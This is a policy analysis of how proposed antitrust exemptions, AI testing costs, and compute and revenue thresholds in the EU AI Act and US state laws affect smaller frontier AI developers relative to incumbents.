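On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would create an antitrust exemption (Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026; Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026). It has not become law, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action beyond its introduction. Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Ashley Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

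The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create two exemptions. Companies could share information or help each other with certain AI security risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development or testing of AI, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. Under both exemptions, practically their only purpose would have to be reducing the risk. A company that was sued would have to prove this, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

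The exemption for sharing information protects competitors well, because it does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation or boycotts. But those exclusions do not apply to agreements that delay or limit AI, which are more dangerous for a smaller developer. The bill also does not confine such agreements to the companies' own models. Large cloud providers might therefore agree not to host any model that had failed a certain test, and then claim the exemption. A court could still find that they had a commercial purpose, but the excluded developer would first need the money to sue.

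It would also have trouble finding out about the agreement. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the department would have to withhold the notices from the public. Secrecy makes sense for a notice that describes how a model could help build a weapon, but the department could publish the names of the parties and the kind of restriction without helping an attacker.

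Schiff's office says the bill covers agreements made through the Frontier Model Forum and other industry consortia, which would presumably include the new authority. Google endorsed the bill and said it would help companies collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". Several AI safety groups that do not sell frontier models, such as the Future of Life Institute, also endorsed it.

Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. The Justice Department can, for instance, issue a "business review letter" that tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *Allied Tube*, for example, steel makers kept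 plastic conduit out of the electrical code. A review letter would be safer for smaller developers than the bill, because it concerns one particular agreement, which the department can object to.

### The dispute over motives

Critics have questioned why the companies want the exemption and the standards body. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote on 13 September that he disputes which companies draft the rules, which ones have a say and whose interests the rules serve.

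The Trump administration called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In November Amodei proposed new legislation, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed as "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

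The argument from commercial motive is that frontier developers would profit so much from safety rules that they have a reason to exaggerate the danger. They spend enormous sums to stay a few months ahead of one another and of cheaper competitors. A joint slowdown would let them spend less without losing their places, and compulsory tests would impose on challengers a cost that the leaders already bear. On this view, the public should distrust both the developers' warnings and their remedies.

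Amodei's November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, contains some of the best evidence against this account. It would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That delay would first affect whichever developer was ahead, often Anthropic itself, and give followers time to catch up, which would be odd if the only aim were to protect a lead. Still, a follower that reached the same level would have to wait too, and a company may accept a small loss now in return for rules that discourage new competitors later.

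The plan's history also counts somewhat against the cartel theory. The three companies first asked for federal oversight, and by most accounts turned to a private body after the White House failed to act. A government supervisor could have overruled them, but they would have written most of the first draft under either plan.

Other critics think self-regulation is too weak. Stan reports that Bill Gates said it was not enough for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Li reports that a participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work was more cynical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation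 mainly to answer outsiders' worries about risk.

Gomez worries that the authority would entrench its founders, and Steele worries that it would weaken standards. Both could be right, because the authority might be strict about the certificate a newcomer needs to win customers and lenient when a founder wants to release a model.

Knowing why a company supports a testing rule does little to show whether the rule is good. If Google supports a rule that every frontier model must pass an outside biology test, it may want to prevent a catastrophe, to burden Cohere, or both. The test costs the same and catches the same dangerous models in each case. The critics also have commercial interests. Cohere competes with the laboratories it accuses, Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down, and Meta would rather not have Google help write its tests. Dismissing arguments because of a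 commercial motive would exclude almost everyone in the debate.

Motives matter when outsiders cannot check the facts. Nobody needs to trust a developer that publishes a test other scientists can repeat, but if three companies tell the Justice Department in a secret notice that a release must wait, the public has only their word that the danger is real. A smaller developer should therefore care more about whether the authority will publish its methods, votes and reasons for refusing a certificate than about why the incumbents want the authority.

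### Evaluators and the companies they test

Independent evaluators could supply some of this checking, but many of them have close ties to the laboratories. Li names two candidates for scientific adviser to the new authority. Beth Barnes is the founder and chief executive of METR, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. If Barnes took the post, the head of an organisation that assesses frontier developers would advise the body that accredits such assessors. If Christiano took it, he would have roles at a developer's foundation, the government's testing unit and the industry's standards body. A director of the OpenAI Foundation would probably not count as independent under FINRA's definition of a public governor, although that rule covers board members, not advisers.

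Such overlaps can arise innocently, because few people have ever run a serious evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and a body that excluded everyone with ties to a laboratory would lose many of the best candidates. But evaluators who work mainly with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI will tend to regard those companies' methods as the standard, even if nobody asks them to.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal data, and often need their permission to publish findings. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that the company had provided. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check that evidence for themselves. METR told readers about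 the redactions and, despite its ties to Anthropic, wrote in a separate public review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

A smaller developer would have less to offer an evaluator, since its models are less interesting to study and it has fewer staff to answer questions. If accredited evaluators are scarce, they may well serve the frontier laboratories first, and smaller developers would get their certificates late. Thomas proposes that the self-regulator employ full-time examiners who report to its board and work separately from the technical staff who design the tests. The examiners' careers would then not depend on any one laboratory's goodwill.

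## What the required testing costs and why size matters

Smaller developers may have to wait for an assessor and also have to pay for one. No developer appears to have published the full cost of a dangerous capability assessment, so an estimate has to start from the parts: task design, computing, elicitation, domain experts, human studies, outside assessors, documentation and retesting. Public prices exist for about half of these.

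### The parts of the bill

Good tasks are expensive to write. METR (2026) estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, cost $2.9 million. Part of the expense is measuring how well people do, since a model's score means little without a comparison. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR had about 460 attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and could use 286 of them. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on human baselines, and additional money on rewards for task writers and on infrastructure.

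Hacking tests can cost even more. Chris Canal's evaluation company, EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Canal would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, so ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million. One frontier developer was unconcerned and told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet.

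A smaller developer can avoid most of this expense by using tests that others have written, as long as those tests still work. Many quickly become too easy for the best models. METR's *Progress Report* (February 2026) described even its expanded set of software tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete almost all of them. A developer well behind the frontier can use an old test for longer, because its model still fails many of the tasks.

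Computing costs depend on the kind of test. Multiple-choice questions are cheap to run, but in an agent test the model works through a long task with software tools, and every step costs money. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests many models in the same way, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is about $4,400 per model. But a single run is weak evidence because agents perform inconsistently. On a customer service benchmark, success could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

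Benchmark prices vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that the Frontier Model Forum lists among the common tests of autonomous abilities. The cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass of the same test costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model, and that a version with images cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive model. PaperBench, in which an agent replicates machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500.

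Most of these benchmarks measure general ability, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of testing for dangerous abilities. The figures are also mostly based on the prices that developers charge customers, which include a profit margin. An incumbent that runs its own model on its own machines avoids that margin, while a startup that rents machines pays a margin to their owner.

No developer appears to have published what it spends on elicitation, in money or staff. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers consult the engineers who did the model's later training, sometimes train the model further in the dangerous subject, and choose the software that lets the model use tools. A poor choice of software is expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compares two combinations of model and software on a web-browsing benchmark. One cost $1,577 and scored 40%, and the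 other cost $171 and scored 42%. A team that doesn't know the better setup in advance may have to pay for both. In a small company, the engineers who could do this work are probably also building the next model.

Domain experts' fees are also unpublished, but their time alone need not cost much. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the five biologists in Anthropic's 16-hour exercise would have earned $16,000 in total if each had worked all 16 hours. In October 2025 the British government valued a contract for an outside review of its AI Security Institute's methods, rather than a test of a model, at about £64,000, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. A startup may find it harder to recruit experts with the right knowledge and clear them to work with dangerous material than to pay them.

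A large human study can cost about as much as a leading biology benchmark. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. METR reported that the study cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year.

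Access to the models did not significantly help people complete the three core tasks. Four people with access completed all three, compared with five without it. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate. A later analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. A developer could save money by recruiting 30 people instead of 153, but the result would be even less conclusive, and a regulator might not accept it.

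Requiring such a study for every model would therefore be very hard on smaller developers. It would also be impractical for everyone else, because four new frontier models came out while this study was running. The Frontier Model Forum calls such studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests using them periodically to assess the general level of risk. METR published a similar proposal from a researcher who helped run the trial, for perhaps two studies a year, possibly with pooled money from AI companies. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a study is easy. The researcher thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such trials, not money.

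*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives rough estimates of the cost of outside audits, which it describes as very uncertain. An audit that takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's own statements might cost $300,000 to $600,000. One in which auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, for example by repeating the company's tests, might cost $1 million or more. An audit with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. These audits would examine a company's safety and security practices as well as its models, so a test for one risk could cost less.

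The paper recommends the cheapest audit as a minimum for frontier AI and the next level for the companies closest to the state of the art. This would partly match the cost to what a developer can afford. But the cheapest audit can miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out, so a regulator worried about a particular model may want more testing.

A European Commission contract gives an idea of what a broad testing programme costs. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids worth €9 million for help assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into five areas of risk and a shared system for agent tests. For each area, contractors may have to hold workshops on how harm could happen, develop private tests, adapt public ones, and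 run studies with human participants on request. The budget is for a regulator that has to check many companies' models, so a single developer could spend less.

Documentation has no comparable price. A developer can reuse much of its safety framework from one model to the next, but each new model needs its own report. Retesting has no published price either. The Frontier Model Forum says that comparing a model with an earlier one takes days, while testing for specific dangerous skills takes a few days to a couple of weeks. It advises treating results as valid for a limited time or leaving a safety margin, because better prompts and tools can bring out new abilities months after release. A developer that left a wide margin would need fewer retests but might have to add unnecessary safeguards.

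### Burden as a share of revenue

A fixed compliance cost is a cost of obeying a rule that does not shrink with a firm's revenue or number of users, such as the cost of writing a safety framework. Other costs arise each time a developer tests a model. If F is the fixed cost per year, v the cost per model tested, n the number of models tested in a year and R the year's revenue, the burden of testing is

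(F + vn) / R

Revenue appears only below the line. A developer that doubles its sales without releasing more models therefore halves its burden.

The following example combines published prices with some assumptions.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Team of four for elicitation, documentation and test software | $1.2 million a year | Assumed cost of $300,000 per person |
| One human study | $1.9 million a year | Reported by METR |
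| Computing | $36,000 per model | Nine benchmarks, each run eight times |
| Domain experts | $16,000 per model | 80 hours at an assumed $200 |
| Outside audit | $450,000 per model | Middle of the lowest range from Brundage and colleagues |

The fixed cost, F, is then $3.1 million a year, and the cost per model, v, is about $0.5 million. A startup with $30 million in annual revenue that tests two models a year would pay about $4.1 million, or about 14% of its revenue.

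Anthropic, the incumbent in this comparison, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion annualized, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. If it tested six models at the same prices, it would pay $6.1 million, or 0.009% of that annualized revenue. The startup would spend a share of its revenue about 1,500 times as large. Anthropic would also pay less per model, $1 million against the startup's $2 million, because it would spread the fixed cost over more models.

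Anthropic surely spends much more than this on testing, since its models need more of it. But even if it spent fifty times as much, about $305 million, its burden would be 0.45%, a thirtieth of the startup's.

The startup's burden depends mostly on which tests the rules require. Without the human study, it falls from 14% to 7%. If the startup's model is behind the frontier and the regulator accepts a comparison with an older model, the startup might need only one employee and the computing, for a burden of about 1.2%. A revenue threshold in the law could reduce the burden to zero.

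Revenue is also a poor measure of what some startups can afford. A company that has not started selling has no revenue, so this formula makes its burden infinite, even though it may have hundreds of millions of dollars from investors. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million. The startup's $4.1 million would be 4% to 8% of that, which its investors would notice but could probably bear. But the formula leaves out delay, which is hardest on a startup waiting to release its only product.

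### Cheaper computing and harder tests

Computing is getting cheaper, but developers do not benefit equally. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied what it cost to run models on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, but the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or increased.

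A smaller developer whose model matches last year's frontier could therefore run last year's tests for perhaps a fifth or a tenth of what the leaders paid, if its model is as efficient as others of its generation. A startup trying to overtake the leaders would instead face the rising price of testing frontier models.

Researchers have also found ways to do less testing. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that older question-and-answer benchmarks could shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent tests, the best reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* stops a run once its outcome is predictable. Methods that preserve the ranking of models may be less useful to a developer that has to show its model stays below a fixed threshold, because that requires an accurate score.

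In the example, however, computing accounts for only $72,000 of the startup's $4.1 million, so making it free would reduce the startup's burden by a quarter of a percentage point. Harder tests could make computing a larger share of the total. Gundlach and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. At that price, running a hundred tasks eight times each would cost $2.4 million.

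The larger savings would have to come from staff costs. AI agents can already help write test tasks, try out prompts and draft reports, and this would benefit a team of four more than a team of a hundred that has already divided up the work. Studies of what novices can do in a laboratory will still need human participants and lab space.

### The €400,000 and 17% estimates

Critics of the AI Act often cite figures that have little to do with frontier testing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats two of them: compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Both figures come from a 2021 study for the Commission by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

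The study assumed an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. It estimated the cost of five duties for high-risk systems: €2,763 for managing training data, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for informing users, €7,764 for human oversight and €10,733 for accuracy and robustness. The total, €29,277, is 17% of the development cost.

The other figure, €400,000, became popular through *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a July 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. The report warned that a small or medium-sized business with one high-risk system could pay up to that amount, mostly for a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls its own work. The CEPS study had put the cost of a quality management system at up to about €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, so setup plus one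 year of maintenance comes to about €400,000.

Researchers at CEPS objected to this use of their work in September 2021. They pointed out that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. Many companies in regulated industries, such as makers of medical devices, already have a quality management system, so they would not have to pay for a new one. The Commission's own estimate for the same €170,000 system was much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 for the supplier and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

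Neither side was discussing frontier models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later, and a frontier system costs hundreds of times more than a €170,000 one. Nobody has shown that testing costs grow in proportion to training costs, so applying the 17% to a $50 million training run, which gives $8.5 million, does not produce a reliable estimate. The estimate for the quality management system is more useful because it is the nearest published price for the documentation that frontier developers need, and it shows how heavy a fixed cost can be for a small firm starting with nothing.

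### How a large firm can gain from a costly rule

An incumbent may support a rule that costs it money because the rule costs its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, sets out this theory for a dominant firm that competes with many smaller ones. If the smaller firms' costs rise, they sell less or charge more, and the dominant firm can raise its own price and lose fewer customers than it otherwise would.

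The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost. If that output is q units, the price rises by Δp and average cost rises by Δc, its profit grows by at least q(Δp − Δc). For example, if a rule costs the firm $1 per unit but lets it charge $3 more, it earns $2 more on each unit. Unlike a firm that cuts prices to ruin its competitors, it doesn't have to lose money first, and it can profit even if every rival survives.

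A dispute in the coal industry shows how this could work. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a 1965 U.S. Supreme Court case, a small coal company alleged that large ones had agreed with the miners' union on high wages for the whole industry. The large mines used more machines and fewer workers per ton, so higher wages would have raised their costs less than those of small mines.

Testing rules easily meet the condition about relative costs. In the example above, Anthropic would recover its testing costs if it could raise its prices by a hundredth of a percent. But the price rise is less certain. A biology test costs the same however many customers a developer serves, unlike higher wages, which make every ton of coal more expensive to produce. A startup that has paid for the test gains nothing by raising its prices, since that would only drive customers away. Testing costs therefore raise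 prices mainly by pushing developers out of the market or discouraging them from entering.

Rivals must also be unable to avoid the rule, and customers must have few alternatives. If a startup with $30 million in revenue closed, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete with one another, and prices would hardly change. A challenger about to reach the frontier threatens the incumbents much more, but it can probably afford the tests. The theory therefore best fits developers between these two, which are strong enough to hold down incumbents' prices but have so little money that a few million dollars in expenses or a few months' delay would stop them.

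### Small firms under the GDPR

Economists have compared firms before and after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect in May 2018. Their comparisons provide evidence of what happens when large and small firms have to obey the same costly digital rule.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and that the entry of new apps fell by half. The effect is large, but a worldwide app store has no obvious comparison group unaffected by the law. Many apps are also hobby projects, whose makers may give up at the first sign of legal trouble.

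Company accounts allow a more direct comparison by size. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies across 61 countries and 34 industries by how exposed they were to the law through their EU sales. Exposed companies' profits fell by 8% on average and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected, as would be expected if compliance costs were fixed.

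Business customers' choices also mattered. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, traffic measurement and other technology. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, but it persisted in advertising.

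These numbers do not apply directly to frontier testing. The GDPR limited the personal data that firms could use, so some of the lost profit probably came from weaker products or advertising rather than paperwork. A testing rule leaves a model unchanged unless the tests find something dangerous. The GDPR also applied to almost every business with European customers, including one-person app makers, while the frontier rules cover a small number of developers. The 17% rise in concentration among web suppliers therefore cannot be used to predict what will happen in a market with a dozen large model developers.

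The websites' behaviour may be a better guide than the size of the effect. One plausible explanation is that they could not easily check whether a small supplier obeyed the law, and felt safer with a well-known one. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model might prefer a developer with an accredited audit for the same reason.

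## Which developers the testing rules cover

A startup that the law exempts pays nothing for compulsory tests, so its burden depends first on where legislators set the threshold for coverage. The EU and three American states have set one. All four laws start from the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations, and only the states add a revenue threshold.

### Thresholds and duties

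| | EU AI Act (systemic-risk rules) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | As in California | Modelled on California's |
| Revenue threshold | None | More than $500 million a year for the main duties | As in California | Modelled on California's |
| Testing duties | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
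| Independent audit | None in the Act, though the Code usually requires outside evaluators | None | None | Every year |
| Dates | In force August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

Only the AI Act directly requires developers to test their models. Under Article 55, the tests must reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, or red-teaming. The Act presumes that a model above the computing threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

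California's law has two tiers of developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A "frontier developer" has trained a model above the computing threshold, and a "large frontier developer" also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. A large developer must follow its own published framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, summarise its risk assessments. A frontier developer with less revenue has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It must also report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to run any tests.

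New York adopted the same definitions after starting with different ones. The RAISE Act originally applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Under an agreement described in National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), legislators then replaced the cost threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The change made no difference to Google or OpenAI, but it spared newcomers that had raised a lot of money and had little revenue.

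New York has also added something close to a registration system. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of a levy. It must renew the statement at least every two years. The levy helps fund the office that oversees the law, and the way the office divides it among developers will matter to a company that has only just passed $500 million.

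Illinois's law is the only one of the three state laws to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from transparency to verification. The law also requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard because frontier developers sell everywhere, which would make Illinois's audit requirement national in effect.

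### Relief for small firms

In the United States, smaller developers get nearly all their relief from the revenue threshold. The startup in the earlier cost example, with $30 million in revenue and a possible testing bill of $4.1 million, would have no testing duties under any of the three state laws. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same bill would be 0.8% of revenue, which it could easily absorb. It is therefore hard to argue that these laws entrench incumbents by making smaller rivals pay for tests.

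The argument is stronger in Europe, where a company with no revenue has to run the full set of tests if its model is covered. Article 56 of the AI Act says that reporting commitments in codes of practice should reflect differences in company size. The Code's safety chapter therefore allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps" (fewer than 750 employees), and gives the example of exempting them from some reporting commitments. Small signatories can also ask the AI Office for support with some of the testing requirements.

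The small mid-cap category at least covers the developer with 400 employees that is too large for Small Business Standards to represent. A company qualifies if it has no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in assets, so an independent laboratory that had raised a billion euros but sold little would still count. But the reporting relief only reduces paperwork. The chapter does not give small firms a shorter test period or a lower standard of elicitation, which are the expensive parts of testing.

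The maximum fine can also be a larger share of a small company's turnover. Article 101 sets it at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €30 million in turnover could be fined half a year's sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to go that high, but a startup's investors would still take the maximum into account.

### How many developers each law reaches

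The Code's drafters assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover 5 to 15 companies, which still seems reasonable. Khan, criticising OpenAI's blueprint, put the number of frontier developers in the United States at about five. A few more companies, such as Amazon and Alibaba, have enough revenue and may have trained a large enough model. Each state law therefore probably covers five to ten large developers, and these would be mostly the same companies under each law.

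Probably very few frontier developers have less than $500 million in revenue, because few companies of that size can afford the training. If a developer rents AI chips for $2 an hour and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Training with 10^25 operations, which is enough to come under the European rules, would cost about $14 million, and a testing bill of $4.1 million would be almost 30% of that.

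All these estimates are rough, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use. Vladimir Nesov, who follows the subject closely, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he lowered that guess after Anthropic disclosed new information in December.

### Efficient models and the computing threshold

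A developer can estimate its computing before training starts. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each word fragment and D is the number of fragments in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. That gives 3.3 × 10^24, less than a tenth as much, yet the model scored higher on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison. The AI Act presumes that the first model poses systemic risk and makes no such presumption about the second.

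Some frontier models now fall below the American threshold too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Many took considerably less. A colleague confirmed that the figure includes the training that follows the main run. Nesov pointed out that Kaplan said "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold.

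California's SB 53 still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations. But the law requires risk assessments only for frontier models, so a Claude model below that threshold does not need one, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes safety reports on such models anyway. A new developer that matched their capabilities with 5 × 10^25 operations, and had never trained a larger model, would have no duties under SB 53, even with $2 billion in revenue. The European threshold is ten times lower and would probably cover it.

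That is good for an efficient newcomer and possibly bad for the public. But if a less efficient newcomer needs 2 × 10^26 operations to build a model that Anthropic can build with 5 × 10^25, the newcomer's model counts as a frontier model and Anthropic's does not. Incumbents keep their best training methods secret, so a computing threshold may favour them over time, although nobody designed it to. In the American states, the revenue threshold limits the harm to small companies in this position, because they would owe only the basic disclosures.

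The gap widens as methods improve. Nesov guesses that techniques new in 2026 let a developer reach the same level of ability with about a third of the computation. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years, and a threshold that once identified frontier models would miss many of them. Models can also gain ability by reasoning for longer during use, and that computation does not count as training.

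Legislators could lower the compute threshold. In California, a cut to 10^25 would cover more of the large companies' models, while the $500 million revenue threshold would still protect small developers from the main duties. In Europe, a cut would directly affect small developers because nothing else protects them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. *Trust but Verify* also lists the choice of companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the law works.

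Another option is to measure the model instead of the effort. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories base common limits partly on "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A smaller developer could measure it at very little expense. But as Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities. Pachocki proposed loss for limits that laboratories would adopt themselves, not for deciding which developers a law covers. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

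A revenue threshold can also miss developers of dangerous models. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no products on sale could train the most dangerous model in the world, and California would require only the basic disclosures and incident reports. The law also looks at revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passed the threshold in February would not become a large developer until the following January. Sparing startups creates these gaps, which matter most for the few startups near the frontier.

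### The White House framework

The federal government chose a threshold based on what a model can do. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and may help it choose those partners. The order rules out a mandatory licence and does not mention computing power or revenue.

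Such a threshold treats efficient and inefficient developers alike, but nobody outside the government can apply it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and the threshold are classified, though the framework itself is not. A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. However, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the White House had not put any one department or official in charge, so a startup without a Washington office might not know whom to ask.

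OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework. On 4 August, the day after officials announced that it was finished, more than ten companies attended a closed meeting about it at the White House. According to Gao, they included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and only those present would learn the details. The participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the text may not have been final. Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the conversations.

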